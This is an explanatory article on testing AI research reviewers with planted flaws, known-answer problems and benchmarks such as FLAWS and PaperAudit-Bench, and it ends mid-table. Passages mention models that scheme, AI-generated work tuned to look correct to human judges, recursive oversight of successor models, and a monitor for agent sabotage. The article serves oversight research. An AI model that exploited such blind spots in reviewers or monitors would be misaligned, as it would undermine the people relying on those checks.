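# Validating AI reviewers on planted flaws and known-answer research problems

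## Why an AI reviewer needs tests with known answers

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a paper, proof or written argument and reports its flaws, often with an overall verdict. Such tools are already entering academic publishing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, points to a partnership under which the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society will add assessments by a commercial tool, Refine.ink, to the journal submission process. The stakes are higher in AI safety, because developers rely on research when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and a flaw that reviewers miss can affect that decision. Validating an AI reviewer means finding out how often it is right before anyone relies on it. The usual method is to give it work whose flaws the tester already knows, or questions with established answers,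 and count how many it gets right.

The reviewer's task depends on the kind of work. For an experiment, it must check whether the procedure measured what its authors claim. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the hypothetical example of a research agent that tests a model for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agent names its test file "scheming_test.py", which leaks the purpose of the test to the model. The result would be suspect even if every number in the write-up were accurate. For a proof, the reviewer must check that each step follows. The same paper lists compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models already produce. For an argument that a model is safe, the reviewer must judge how much the evidence bears on the conclusion,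 for instance how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave can reveal about a more capable model that was not trained that way.

Bowkis and colleagues use a scale from the alignment researcher Jan Leike that runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, with proofs at the crisp end. Crisp tasks have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Judging a safety argument is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues say alignment research has a disproportionate number of these. An experiment usually mixes the two, because the code either runs or fails but the interpretation is open to dispute.

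Even on crisp material, some of a reviewer's findings are much harder to check than others. If a comment names a flaw, an expert can turn to the relevant page and check it. To confirm a verdict of "no serious problems", someone would have to review the whole work again, and better than the AI did, since a second reading that finds nothing may have missed the same flaw. Unfortunately, wrongly reporting no serious problems is also the more harmful mistake, because it lets an unsound safety argument through.

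### The circle

One might reply that people should simply check the AI's reviews. The difficulty with this reply comes out when the reasoning is set down in steps:

1. There is more research than people can review.
2. So an AI reviewer reviews it.
3. The AI reviewer makes mistakes, so somebody must check its reviews.
4. To check a review properly a person would have to read the work itself, which step 1 rules out.
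5. So a second AI checks the reviews.
6. The second AI also makes mistakes, and they may be the same mistakes.

Adding a third AI leads straight back to step 3.

Step 1 is part description and part forecast. Litvak observes that AI assistance is starting to increase the number of papers, and thinks people lack the collective attention to review them all. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same of automated safety research, and add that reviewers under pressure to get through a lot of AI-generated work will catch even fewer of its errors.

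Step 6 needs more support, since two independent checkers would be a real improvement on one. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI checkers are independent. AI systems may share weights, training data and training processes, and agents trained against the same reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) inherit its systematic biases. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the effect, but Litvak's results come closer to a measurement. He planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers and, between March and June 2026, ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so they often missed different errors and a second opinion is worth having.

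Every system missed the other seven errors. If the eleven entries on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, and all the errors had been equally hard to find, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, or about 1 in 6,500. The expected number of such errors in a set of 100 would be close to zero. But the errors certainly differed in difficulty, and some of the entries are the same model at different settings, so the seven misses do not prove that shared training is to blame. Almost any reader may have missed those errors. The cause hardly matters for the circle, though, because a user who took the fact that no system flagged an error as confirmation would have been wrong seven times.

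All seven were omissions. Litvak had removed from one paper the disclosures about pre-registration (a public record of the analysis plan, made before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and kept the favorable ones. No system mentioned the omission. Comparing the systems with one another would not have revealed this, and Litvak could detect it only because he had a list of what he had removed.

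A further circularity arises when the research concerns the reviewer's own successor. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, human researchers and many instances of one AI, "Agent N", together assess whether the next model, Agent N+1, is scheming. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. If the early systems consistently miss some kind of flaw, later assessments could miss it too, without anyone having a reason to look for it.

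### What the tester knows

A planted flaw is an error, omission or false argument that a tester deliberately puts into a piece of work. It breaks the circle at step 3. For example, the tester deletes the sentence in a paper that explains how the authors calculated their main outcome, writes down what is now missing, and gives the altered paper to the AI reviewer. The tester can then use those notes to check whether the review mentions the gap. This does not require the tester to be a better reviewer than the AI, as checking an ordinary verdict would.

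Known-answer problems provide the same kind of independent check for research questions. The tester asks a question that a completed experiment or proof has already answered, and withholds the answer from the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using completed research that lies beyond a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Older research carries a risk of contamination, meaning that the reviewer saw the test item or its answer in training and can repeat the answer without judging anything.

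A test with known answers shows whether the reviewer was right about the test papers, but it gives only a track record from which to judge the reviewer on the next real submission. The test can also still depend on AI judgement. Litvak developed his benchmark in collaboration with the model Claude and used a language model to decide whether each system's comments matched the planted errors. He spot-checked cases but did not go through all 100 errors by hand. Comparing a comment with a written description of a flaw is surely easier than finding the flaw, so the test depends on AI judgement less than it would without known answers. Still, somebody has to check the matching before the score can count as independent of AI judgement.

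### The basic measures, on ten papers

In a hypothetical test, a tester plants one flaw in each of ten papers and keeps the unaltered versions as clean copies. "Clean" means only that the tester has added nothing. These copies may still contain natural flaws, which are unintentional errors by the authors. The AI reviewer reads the ten altered papers and reports nine flaws. Seven are planted, and the other two turn out not to be flaws.

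The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports. The reviewer reported 7 of the 10 planted flaws, so its detection rate is 70%. The false-flag share is the share of reported flaws that are not real, here 2 of 9, or about 22%. The remaining 78% is the precision. The detection rate and the false-flag share have different denominators, and neither determines the other. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers in which the reviewer reports a serious flaw. The tester cannot measure it on the ten altered papers, because none of them is sound, and would need, say, ten further papers that specialists have examined and found sound. If the reviewer reported a serious flaw in one of those, its false-alarm rate would be 10%.

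A detection rate alone makes reviewers that complain a lot look better than they are. In Litvak's test, one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors with 704 comments, about 70 per paper, while a version of Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227 comments. Which is more useful depends on how many of the remaining comments were right. Litvak could not determine this because the original papers had their own problems, which nobody had assessed.

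The small example has the same difficulty, because it assumes we know which flags "turn out to be wrong". A flag that matches no planted flaw may be a mistake, or it may be a natural flaw that the tester never noticed. Someone has to decide which it is, and also whether a vague remark about "unclear measures" counts as having found the deleted sentence. These decisions are called adjudication, and all of the figures above depend on them.

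### Seeded bugs and doctored manuscripts

The method is much older than language models. Software engineers in the 1970s called it error seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits the first suggestion to internal memoranda by Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM and described the technique in a 1972 technical report. The 1977 report traces the idea to wildlife censuses, in which biologists add marked animals to a population and count how many turn up in the next catch. Pfleeger (1998) describes the procedure in *Software Quality*. One member of the test team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for faults of any kind. If they find 70 of 100 seeded faults, and they find the program's original faults at the same rate, about 30% of the original faults are still in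 the code.

The 1977 report starts from what it calls "the rash assumption that basically the process works". It concedes that some errors seem easy for any debugger to find while others are consistently hard, in which case the method's estimate would cover only the easier ones. Pfleeger's more basic objection is that seeded faults should resemble the real ones, but a tester does not know what the real ones are like before finding them. Records from similar past projects help, where they exist. Both problems apply to AI reviewers in much the same way.

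Medical editors have used planted flaws to test human reviewers. *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee et al., 1998) reports a randomised trial at a general medical journal. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers in five groups. The groups differed in whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, and one group did not know that a study was under way. The researchers received 221 reports. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

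Schroter, Black and colleagues then ran a larger trial at the *BMJ*, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They took three published papers on randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers received the papers one at a time over several months, and two of the three groups had training after the first paper. Two researchers, who did not know who had written each review or which group the reviewer was in, counted the major errors each review identified. Their counts agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). After training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. This advantage was no longer apparent six months after the training.

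Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) examined the errors reviewers found in the same trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33%. They noticed biased randomisation most often, but fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection found it in any of the papers.

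These figures probably misstate how reviewers perform in ordinary work, though it is unclear whether they are too high or too low. Some participants may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Others searched the literature and discovered that the manuscript derived from a published article. Some of these assumed it must be good, while others realised it had been tampered with and looked harder. The gap between the 30% and the 71% of Litvak's best system does not show that the system is better than human reviewers, because the papers, fields and errors were all different.

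The trials undermine agreement with human reviewers as a test of an AI reviewer, even though journals have plenty of human reviews to compare against. Suppose the answer key for a *BMJ* test paper with nine major errors listed only the three that a typical reviewer reported. An AI reviewer that reported the same three would get full marks despite missing six, and one that found all nine would appear to have raised six false flags. Litvak rejects human review as a gold standard for a related reason, that its quality varies so widely. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human feedback pushes AI-generated research towards looking correct to human judges, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people do not spot. Agreement with people is least informative about these errors, whereas a planted flaw stays on the tester's list whether or not any human reviewer would have noticed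 it.

Suppose an AI reviewer finds nine in ten planted flaws and seldom objects to sound work. This result shows only how it handles flaws that a tester could think of, in papers that a tester chose. A safety team wants to know whether the reviewer's silence about a new paper means that the paper is probably sound. That inference requires transfer, meaning that performance on the test items holds on the work for which the team will use the reviewer. Some of that work will concern conceptual questions, on which people can weigh arguments but have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method of reaching an answer. It is unclear what a good score on planted flaws implies about the reviewer's verdicts on those questions.

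## Planting flaws that are real, hard to see and varied

The meaning of a score on planted flaws depends first on what the tester planted. A reviewer may catch every reversed plus sign in a set of papers and still miss an experiment that cannot support its conclusion. Testers usually start by choosing source papers, then decide which kinds of flaw to plant and how many, insert them, and check the result. Each decision changes the detection rate, sometimes by as much as switching reviewers would.

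### Choosing the papers and the flaws

Source papers, like known-answer problems, should be newer than the reviewer's training data, because a reviewer that remembers the original could notice that a passage has changed without understanding what is wrong with it. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, that first appeared online after January 2025. Four of the five models tested had stated knowledge cutoffs no later than that month. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a cutoff of March 2025 and may have been trained on some of the papers. Developers may also train a model on newer material after the main training run, so a model may have been trained on papers published after its stated cutoff.

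A reviewer with web access can get round the cutoff. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which presents a pipeline for inserting contradictions into manuscripts, points out that an online search cannot directly find an error that exists only in the test copy. But a search can find the original paper, as it did for some of the *BMJ* reviewers, and comparing the two copies reveals the edit. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, suggests masking identifying details or restricting web access during the test.

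The papers also need to be sound, because an unplanted mistake can distract the reviewer from the planted one. Xi and colleagues relied on acceptance at a peer-reviewed conference. For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, taking 220 papers that three leading AI conferences had picked for oral presentation in 2025 because they expected these to contain few obvious errors.

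The next step is to list the types of flaw to plant. Tu and colleagues used eight: fabricated or misused evidence, invalid reasoning in the method, flawed experimental protocols, claims that go beyond the results, contradictions between sections, false or misleading citations, missing disclosures, and rhetoric that exaggerates a paper's novelty. Litvak used 62 categories for his psychology papers, based partly on a checklist for spotting problematic clinical trials.

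Xi and colleagues chose not to use a list of flaw types. They argue that a fixed list covers only some of the mistakes people make, and that a flaw taken from it may have little to do with what a given paper claims. Instead, they started from each paper's main claims and asked for errors that would undermine them. This method doesn't guarantee variety. Of the 713 errors in the finished benchmark, 361 were faulty assumptions and only 19 were misreported results. A tester could get both variety and relevance to the paper's claims by picking a flaw type from a list and then a claim for the flaw to undermine.

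The number of flaws per copy is a compromise between realism and the amount of data each paper yields. FLAWS has one error per paper, which is closer to an ordinary good submission but requires many papers. Tu and colleagues had models propose 10 to 20 per paper, and more than 10 on average survived quality control. This yields far more data from each paper, but less than the count suggests, because a reviewer that reads one paper badly will miss several flaws at once. Ten flaws in each of ten papers are therefore worth less than one flaw in each of a hundred papers. A reviewer that notices one planted flaw may also read the rest of the paper more closely.

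Whoever plants the flaws also needs to decide how severe they should be. Xi and colleagues wanted only errors that would undermine a main claim. The edits in PaperAudit-Bench range from invalid derivations to boastful phrasing, and the model that inserted them labelled each one easy, medium or hard. Those labels describe how hard a flaw is to see, which is separate from how much damage it does. For example, a wrong page number in a citation may be very hard to spot but have no effect on the paper's claims.

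### Three ways to insert a flaw

The most expensive way to plant flaws is to employ a specialist. For *SciReview*, a benchmark from ICML 2026, experts wrote research texts, and a domain expert then inserted a few natural-looking errors into each and explained in writing why they were wrong. The rules excluded mistakes that a reader could find by looking something up, falsehoods with no support in the text, and edits that made the text incoherent. A second abstract for *SciReview* adds that the rules excluded rewritten definitions that left the text coherent, presumably because authors may define their terms as they like. A reader should be able to detect the remaining errors only by working through the reasoning again.

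GPT-5.4 had the highest average detection rate on SciReview, 62%. No model found all the errors in more than one item. Expert insertion is probably the best choice for flaws of judgement, because a specialist knows which mistakes people in the field make and can defend each one. However, the method does not scale, and the flaws reflect what a few experts thought of.

Using language models to write errors is much cheaper. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together wrote 13,179 candidate errors for FLAWS. In PaperAudit-Bench, each model that inserted errors read a paper and returned a list of edits. Each edit contained a passage copied exactly from the paper, a replacement, and an explanation of the error. A program then made the replacements, so the testers had an exact record of every change.

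The difficulty of the flaws depends on the model that wrote them. When models read the PaperAudit-Bench papers section by section, they found on average 62% of the errors planted by GPT-5 but only 43% of those planted by Grok 4. Tu and colleagues also report that models were often more precise on errors they had planted themselves, which may be because a model has similar habits when writing errors and when looking for them. Using several models to plant flaws helps, as does excluding results where a model looked for its own flaws. Tu and colleagues used eight models to plant errors. Xi and colleagues used two, and left the same-model results out of their ranking.

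The remaining method is to delete something the reader needs. Litvak turned to it because his first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. He removed a statistical transformation from one paper whose meta-analysis required it. Deletion adds no new sentence whose style could reveal the edit, and it imitates the omissions authors often make. Deletions are also hard for language models to detect. In AbsenceBench, a test Litvak cites, models did badly at identifying which parts of a document were missing, even with the original and the shortened version side by side.

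Missing disclosures were among the easier flaws to find in Tu and colleagues' PaperAudit-Bench, which seems at first to contradict this. GPT-5, reading section by section, found 83% of those that it had planted itself. They were probably easier to find because the edits always replaced the original passage with other text. A reader can object to the wording of a weakened risk statement, but can only notice a pure deletion by knowing what ought to be there.

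For the same reason, a deletion needs more checking than it seems to. The missing information may appear elsewhere in the paper, such as in an appendix, in which case the tester has planted no flaw. Whether its absence counts as a flaw also depends on what the field expects authors to report, which is fairly settled for clinical trials but much less so for alignment experiments.

### How FLAWS produces and filters its errors

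Xi and colleagues began with 623 papers. They had a language model list each paper's main falsifiable claims and then, for each claim, write one error that would undermine it, changing several passages if necessary to keep the text coherent. They instructed the model to write a conceptual error that resembled a genuine mistake by the authors and that a reader could identify from the text alone. Ideally, noticing the error would take graduate-level reasoning.

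One of the source papers concerns reviewers who collude by bidding for each other's conference submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claim that undetected colluders could secure up to 30% of the papers they targeted. In the original experiments, the score that matched a reviewer to a paper was half their text similarity, and a bid doubled it. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid added 0.1 instead. At a text similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but in the altered paper it raises the score only to 0.36. Bids now have much less influence, so the method as described probably could not produce the 30% that the paper still reports.

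This edit is clever because no two sentences contradict each other, but it is also borderline. Adding a fixed bonus is a legitimate way to model bids, and a reader could not be sure the 30% was wrong without running the assignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the error, did not find it when it later searched the finished PDF. Grok 4 quoted the altered formula as the sixth of seven suspicious passages.

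Each error then had to pass a series of filters:

1. A fresh instance of the inserting model checked that the edit introduced an error, and did not simply announce one or point out a weakness the paper already had.
2. Another instance, with the explanation in front of it, judged whether a reviewer would find the error too easily.
3. A program looked for the original passage in the paper and discarded the edit if it found no close match, which usually meant that the model had misquoted.
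4. A further instance searched the altered paper, knowing that someone had broken a claim in it. If it found the error, Xi and colleagues discarded it.
5. The altered paper had to compile into a PDF.

| Errors left after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Judgement of easiness | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Search for the passage | 2,971 | 1,358 |
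| Search by the inserting model | 1,560 | 632 |
| PDF compilation | 1,287 | 468 |
| Random choice of one per paper | 448 | 265 |

The last row adds up to the benchmark's 713 paper-error pairs. Human annotators examined errors in 59 papers and judged 53 of Gemini's 59 and 57 of GPT-5's 59 to be valid. The invalid ones restated an assumption, reframed a simplification, or pointed out a limitation already implicit in the paper. The automatic validity check, which removed fewer than 1% of the errors, had let these through. The later filters may have made the problem worse, because a passage with nothing wrong in it is very hard to identify as an error.

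Xi and colleagues then tested five models from 2025. Each could return up to ten passages, in order of seriousness, and succeeded if one of them matched the error. GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 35.2%, Grok 4 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%. When only the first passage counted, GPT-5 still led, with 9%. Results were similar on a smaller set of 115 errors in computer science papers outside machine learning, where GPT-5 found 46.3%. Newer models have replaced all five, so these rates are a poor guide to how current reviewers perform.

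### How much of the score comes from the filter

More basically, 39.1% should not be read as the share of serious errors that GPT-5 would find, because the planted errors were selected to be hard to detect, which partly explains the low rate. Xi and colleagues told the filtering model to keep an error only if a language model reviewing the PDF would find it "on average less than around 20% of the time". They then discarded every error that the inserting model itself found.

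The effect can be large. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Its true detection rate is 45%. Now suppose the reviewer searches the papers once and the errors it finds are discarded. A fifth of the easy errors and nine-tenths of the hard ones remain, so about 82% of those left are hard. If the reviewer searches again with the same probabilities, it finds about 23% of the remaining errors, so its score halves even though its ability hasn't changed.

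PaperAudit-Bench allows a rough check on whether something like this happened in FLAWS. In a single reading of each PaperAudit-Bench paper, all ten detecting models found a larger share of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini 2.5's. GPT-5 found 72% of its own and 45% of Gemini's. In FLAWS, by contrast, all five models did worse on GPT-5's errors, and GPT-5 found 31% of its own and 44% of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may write subtler errors or that Gemini may filter less strictly. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the PaperAudit-Bench results. The second fits the table, in which 93% of GPT-5's errors had been filtered out by the end of the inserting model's search, compared with 61% of Gemini's. The papers and instructions differed between the two benchmarks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

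Treating 20% as a known ceiling cannot undo the effect. The figure was an instruction to a model, and the two models applied it very differently. GPT-5 rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy, while Gemini rejected 16%. The instruction also concerned a reviewer asked generally to review the paper, while the models in the test were asked specifically to look for errors and had ten attempts.

The filter also changed the mix of errors. Implementation errors, such as a mismatch between how the authors trained a system and how they used it, made up 24% of GPT-5's valid errors but only 6% of its share of the finished benchmark. This loss matters to anyone testing a reviewer of alignment experiments. Xi and colleagues examined some of the discarded errors and found trivial mathematics, direct contradictions, plainly infeasible methods and conflicts with well-known principles. There are good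 reasons to leave out contradictions, but real authors sometimes make obvious mistakes, and a benchmark without any can't be used to test whether a reviewer catches them.

The filtering distorts comparisons between reviewers less than it distorts their absolute detection rates. GPT-5's detection rate fell by about 30% between Gemini's errors and the errors that GPT-5 itself had failed to find, and the rates for DeepSeek and Grok fell by similar amounts. To estimate absolute rates, a tester would have to keep the easy errors and report them separately. SciReview partly does this by trying its errors on several frontier models and sorting them into a baseline and a challenging tier.

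### Signs of a badly planted flaw

If the flaws are too easy to find, every model scores near the maximum, as happened with Litvak's first set. The test then cannot rank the models or show how well any of them would find subtler flaws.

"Flaws" that are really defensible choices have the opposite effect. Every reviewer misses them, including those that do well on the rest. A very hard flaw produces the same pattern, so scores alone cannot separate the two. Abram advises verifying that a machine-made error is an error and not an acceptable variation. The most convincing check is probably to show specialists the altered passage without the explanation and see whether they object after thinking about it. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why each of its edits caused an error. They put the edits through validation and verification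 before insertion, then audited a sample of 40 by hand.

Some planted errors are real but impossible to detect. In one PaperAudit-Bench paper, GPT-5 changed the reported computing time from 30 hours to 8. The new figure is false, but a reader who has only the manuscript cannot tell. GPT-5 had trouble detecting this kind of error in every mode Tu and colleagues tried. Such errors lower every reviewer's detection rate without measuring its judgement.

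When the source paper has mistakes of its own, several reviewers tend to raise the same objection, which is not on the tester's list. In FLAWS, a reviewer may use one of its ten slots on such a mistake. Reviewing the clean copies first and recording the flaws found prevents some of this.

The most common weakness of planted flaws is that they contradict the rest of the paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) relies on find-and-replace edits that change a number in the abstract so that it conflicts with a table, reverse a trend in one place but not another, or misdescribe a figure. *Beyond Imitation* inserts contradictions by design. Nguyen and colleagues include sign flips and changed subscripts among their error types. A reader can find most of these by comparing passages or redoing a line of algebra, without judging whether the study was sensible. Abram recommends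 errors with consistent algebra but wrong physics, such as a formula applied outside the conditions in which it holds.

Edits of this kind are not always easy to detect. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. Many of the missed errors were numerical inconsistencies, and in some cases the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. A poor score on contradictions is therefore informative, but a good score supports only the narrower conclusion that the reviewer compares passages carefully. In PaperAudit-Bench, models generally did better on explicit inconsistencies and logical flaws than on claims that went beyond the evidence, which would matter a great deal to a safety team.

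The edit may also leave a trace unrelated to the flaw, such as a sudden change of style or a reference to a table that no longer exists. As a control, the tester can have the same model reword some sound passages without changing their meaning. If the reviewer flags these as often as the flawed ones, it is reacting to the rewording.

### A worked example from an alignment paper

Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 corrupt a set of papers, one of which presents STAIR, a method for training language models to reason about safety before they answer. The paper claims this makes models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Part of the evidence is an improved score on StrongReject, a benchmark of such prompts.

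Suppose a model's training data contained none of the StrongReject prompts, so its score reflects how it handles requests it has not seen. The tester undermines this claim by changing a sentence about the training data to say that the StrongReject prompts were included "to broaden coverage". GPT-5 made an edit like this. The reported score stays the same, but the model may now have scored well because it was trained on the test prompts.

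The tester must first check that this is a flaw. The authors could defend training on one part of StrongReject and testing on another, so the edited text must rule out that reading. A specialist who sees only the edited version should conclude that the score does not support the claim about new jailbreaks. The flaw is serious because a developer might release a model based on that claim, though results on other benchmarks would still stand.

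Next, the tester searches the rest of the paper for anything that conflicts with the edit. The STAIR appendix described how the authors had kept evaluation prompts out of the training data. If that description stayed in, a reviewer could find the flaw by noticing that two passages disagree. GPT-5 removed the description in a separate edit, which Tu and colleagues count as a different error. It would be better to count the two edits as one flaw. The removal on its own is an omission, and a reviewer could fairly say only that the authors should report whether they checked for overlap.

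The tester should then try the flaw on a few models and record the result, but keep the flaw even if the models find it. GPT-5 identified the contamination mainly when it read the paper section by section with a summary of the whole, or in a still more thorough mode. A quick single reading was better suited to exaggerated claims and mismatched numbers. The contamination has a reasonable level of difficulty, because finding it means connecting the training data in one section with the evaluation in another.

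Finally, someone has to read the original paper for natural flaws that affect the same claim as the planted one. STAIR had at least one candidate. GPT-5 objected that STAIR used GPT-4o both to prepare training data and to grade the StrongReject answers, which might favour models trained on GPT-4o's preferences. Tu and colleagues regard this as a substantive concern, though nobody had planted it. A reviewer that raised it but missed the contamination would have given a good reason to doubt the StrongReject result without finding the planted flaw.

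## Deciding what counts as a catch and what as a false flag

The tester has to judge whether a review, which is several pages of free text, identifies each planted flaw. A reviewer that writes "the training data contain the StrongReject prompts" has clearly found the contamination planted in the STAIR paper. One that writes "readers should treat the StrongReject results with caution" may have noticed it, or may write something similar about every benchmark. Reviews contain many such vague remarks, so the detection rate depends heavily on whether the tester counts them as catches.

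### One review under three rules

Take an invented paper about a monitor, a model that reads the logs of an AI coding agent and raises an alarm if it sees sabotage. The tester plants four flaws:

- The methods section now says that the authors chose the alarm threshold using the test logs.
- The abstract gives a detection rate of 92%, while the results table still gives 82%.
- The conclusion covers agents from any developer, though every agent in the experiment came from one.
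- The sentence explaining who labelled the logs as sabotage is gone.

The AI reviewer makes five comments, which the tester marks under three different rules.

| Comment | Same topic as a planted flaw | Right place | Right place and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Section 3 sets the threshold on the test logs, so the reported rate is too high." | yes | yes | yes |
| "The 92% in the abstract is implausible for such a small model." | yes | yes | no |
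| "The authors should discuss generalisability." | yes | no | no |
| "The data section does not say who labelled the logs." | yes | yes | yes |
| "The earlier monitors had less computing power, so the comparison is unfair." | no | no | no |
| Detection rate | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The same review scores 100%, 75% or 50%, depending on the rule for counting a catch. The strictest rule best shows whether the review would be useful. An author who answered the second comment would defend the size of the model and leave the contradiction in the abstract, and the third comment would fit almost any paper.

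The rule also affects the count of false flags. One of the five comments matches nothing on the list under the most lenient rule, and three match nothing under the strictest. Some of these unmatched comments may still be fair objections to natural flaws, so testers usually count false flags separately, on clean copies.

A rule can also be too strict. A deleted sentence has no location, so the tester should accept any comment that points to where the missing information belongs. In the test of the review agent *ProReviewer*, a catch counted only if the flaw appeared in the review's list of weaknesses, so a reviewer that raised the same flaw as a question to the authors would have got no credit. It's best to settle such cases before reading any reviews, because afterwards testers may be tempted to favour the system they prefer.

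Under any of these rules, a reviewer can raise its detection rate by writing more. The usual remedy is to cap the number of comments and ask for the most serious first. In FLAWS, GPT-5's detection rate was more than four times as high with a cap of ten passages as with a cap of one. A sensible cap is the number of comments someone would actually follow up, and reporting the detection rate at several caps also helps.

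### Using models as judges

Matching comments to flaws by hand takes a long time, so most testers use a language model as the judge. It receives the review and a description of the planted flaw, and decides whether the review identifies the flaw. *ProReviewer* used a single small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and accepted a match only when the judge reported high confidence. When people checked 50 of its decisions, they confirmed 88% of the catches it had credited. The mistakes resembled the third comment in the table. For example, the judge could credit a general request to discuss generalisability as a catch when the planted flaw was a claim about several domains that the experiments did not support.

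A single judge may also favour reviews written by models from its own developer. Testers can guard against this by having a panel of judges from different developers decide by majority vote. They still need to check a sample by hand, because the judges can agree on a wrong answer. The sample should include both accepted and rejected matches, since an overly strict judge's mistakes are all among the rejections.

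### A test with 357 planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, combined most of these precautions. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine learning preprints from 15 July 2026, both later than the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies, each with four planted errors, one each in a citation, the numbers, the mathematics and the general content. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors.

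A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a number in the abstract, while a blatant one made two complementary percentages add up to 115%. Citation errors ranged from slightly misquoting a cited value to reversing the cited paper's conclusion. Subtle general errors included typos, clear ones included references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper, and blatant ones included contradictions between the abstract and the main text.

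Twelve AI reviewers took part. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with almost 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, also reviewed them once with each prompt. Three more were publicly available review tools. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues had built themselves. It has separate modules for citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues, and always downloads cited papers to check selected claims against them.

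Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted on whether each review had identified each error. If they disagreed or were unsure, one of them looked again with the full paper. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and the second look reversed 2.7%. Any two judges' votes had a correlation of at least 0.90. High agreement is unsurprising because the judges were comparing reviews with a written list.

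The table shows the detection rates, in percent, of Skepthical and the four systems that used the long prompt. Each cell lists the rate for astrophysics first, then machine learning.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
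| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |

Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics was statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning was not. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the first 15 pages, found 41% of the astrophysics errors and was not tested on machine learning. Two small open-weight reviewers found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field.

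The citation results differ most between the fields. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the citation errors by what a reader would need to find them. General knowledge of the field was enough to find 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning (for example, a famous method credited to the wrong paper) but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. This explained about a quarter of the three single models' improvement in machine learning. The rest probably came from their greater familiarity with the machine learning literature. Skepthical, which read the cited papers, did about equally well in both fields. Alignment papers often cite work only weeks old, which a model can't know from training, so a reviewer that isn't required to look up citations may do worse on them than on the machine learning papers.

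Severity affected detection less consistently than one might expect. These are average detection rates, in percent, again with astrophysics first. They exclude the two reviewers that found almost nothing.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9 / 22 | 13 / 31 | 24 / 52 |
| Numbers | 54 / 57 | 59 / 70 | 72 / 71 |
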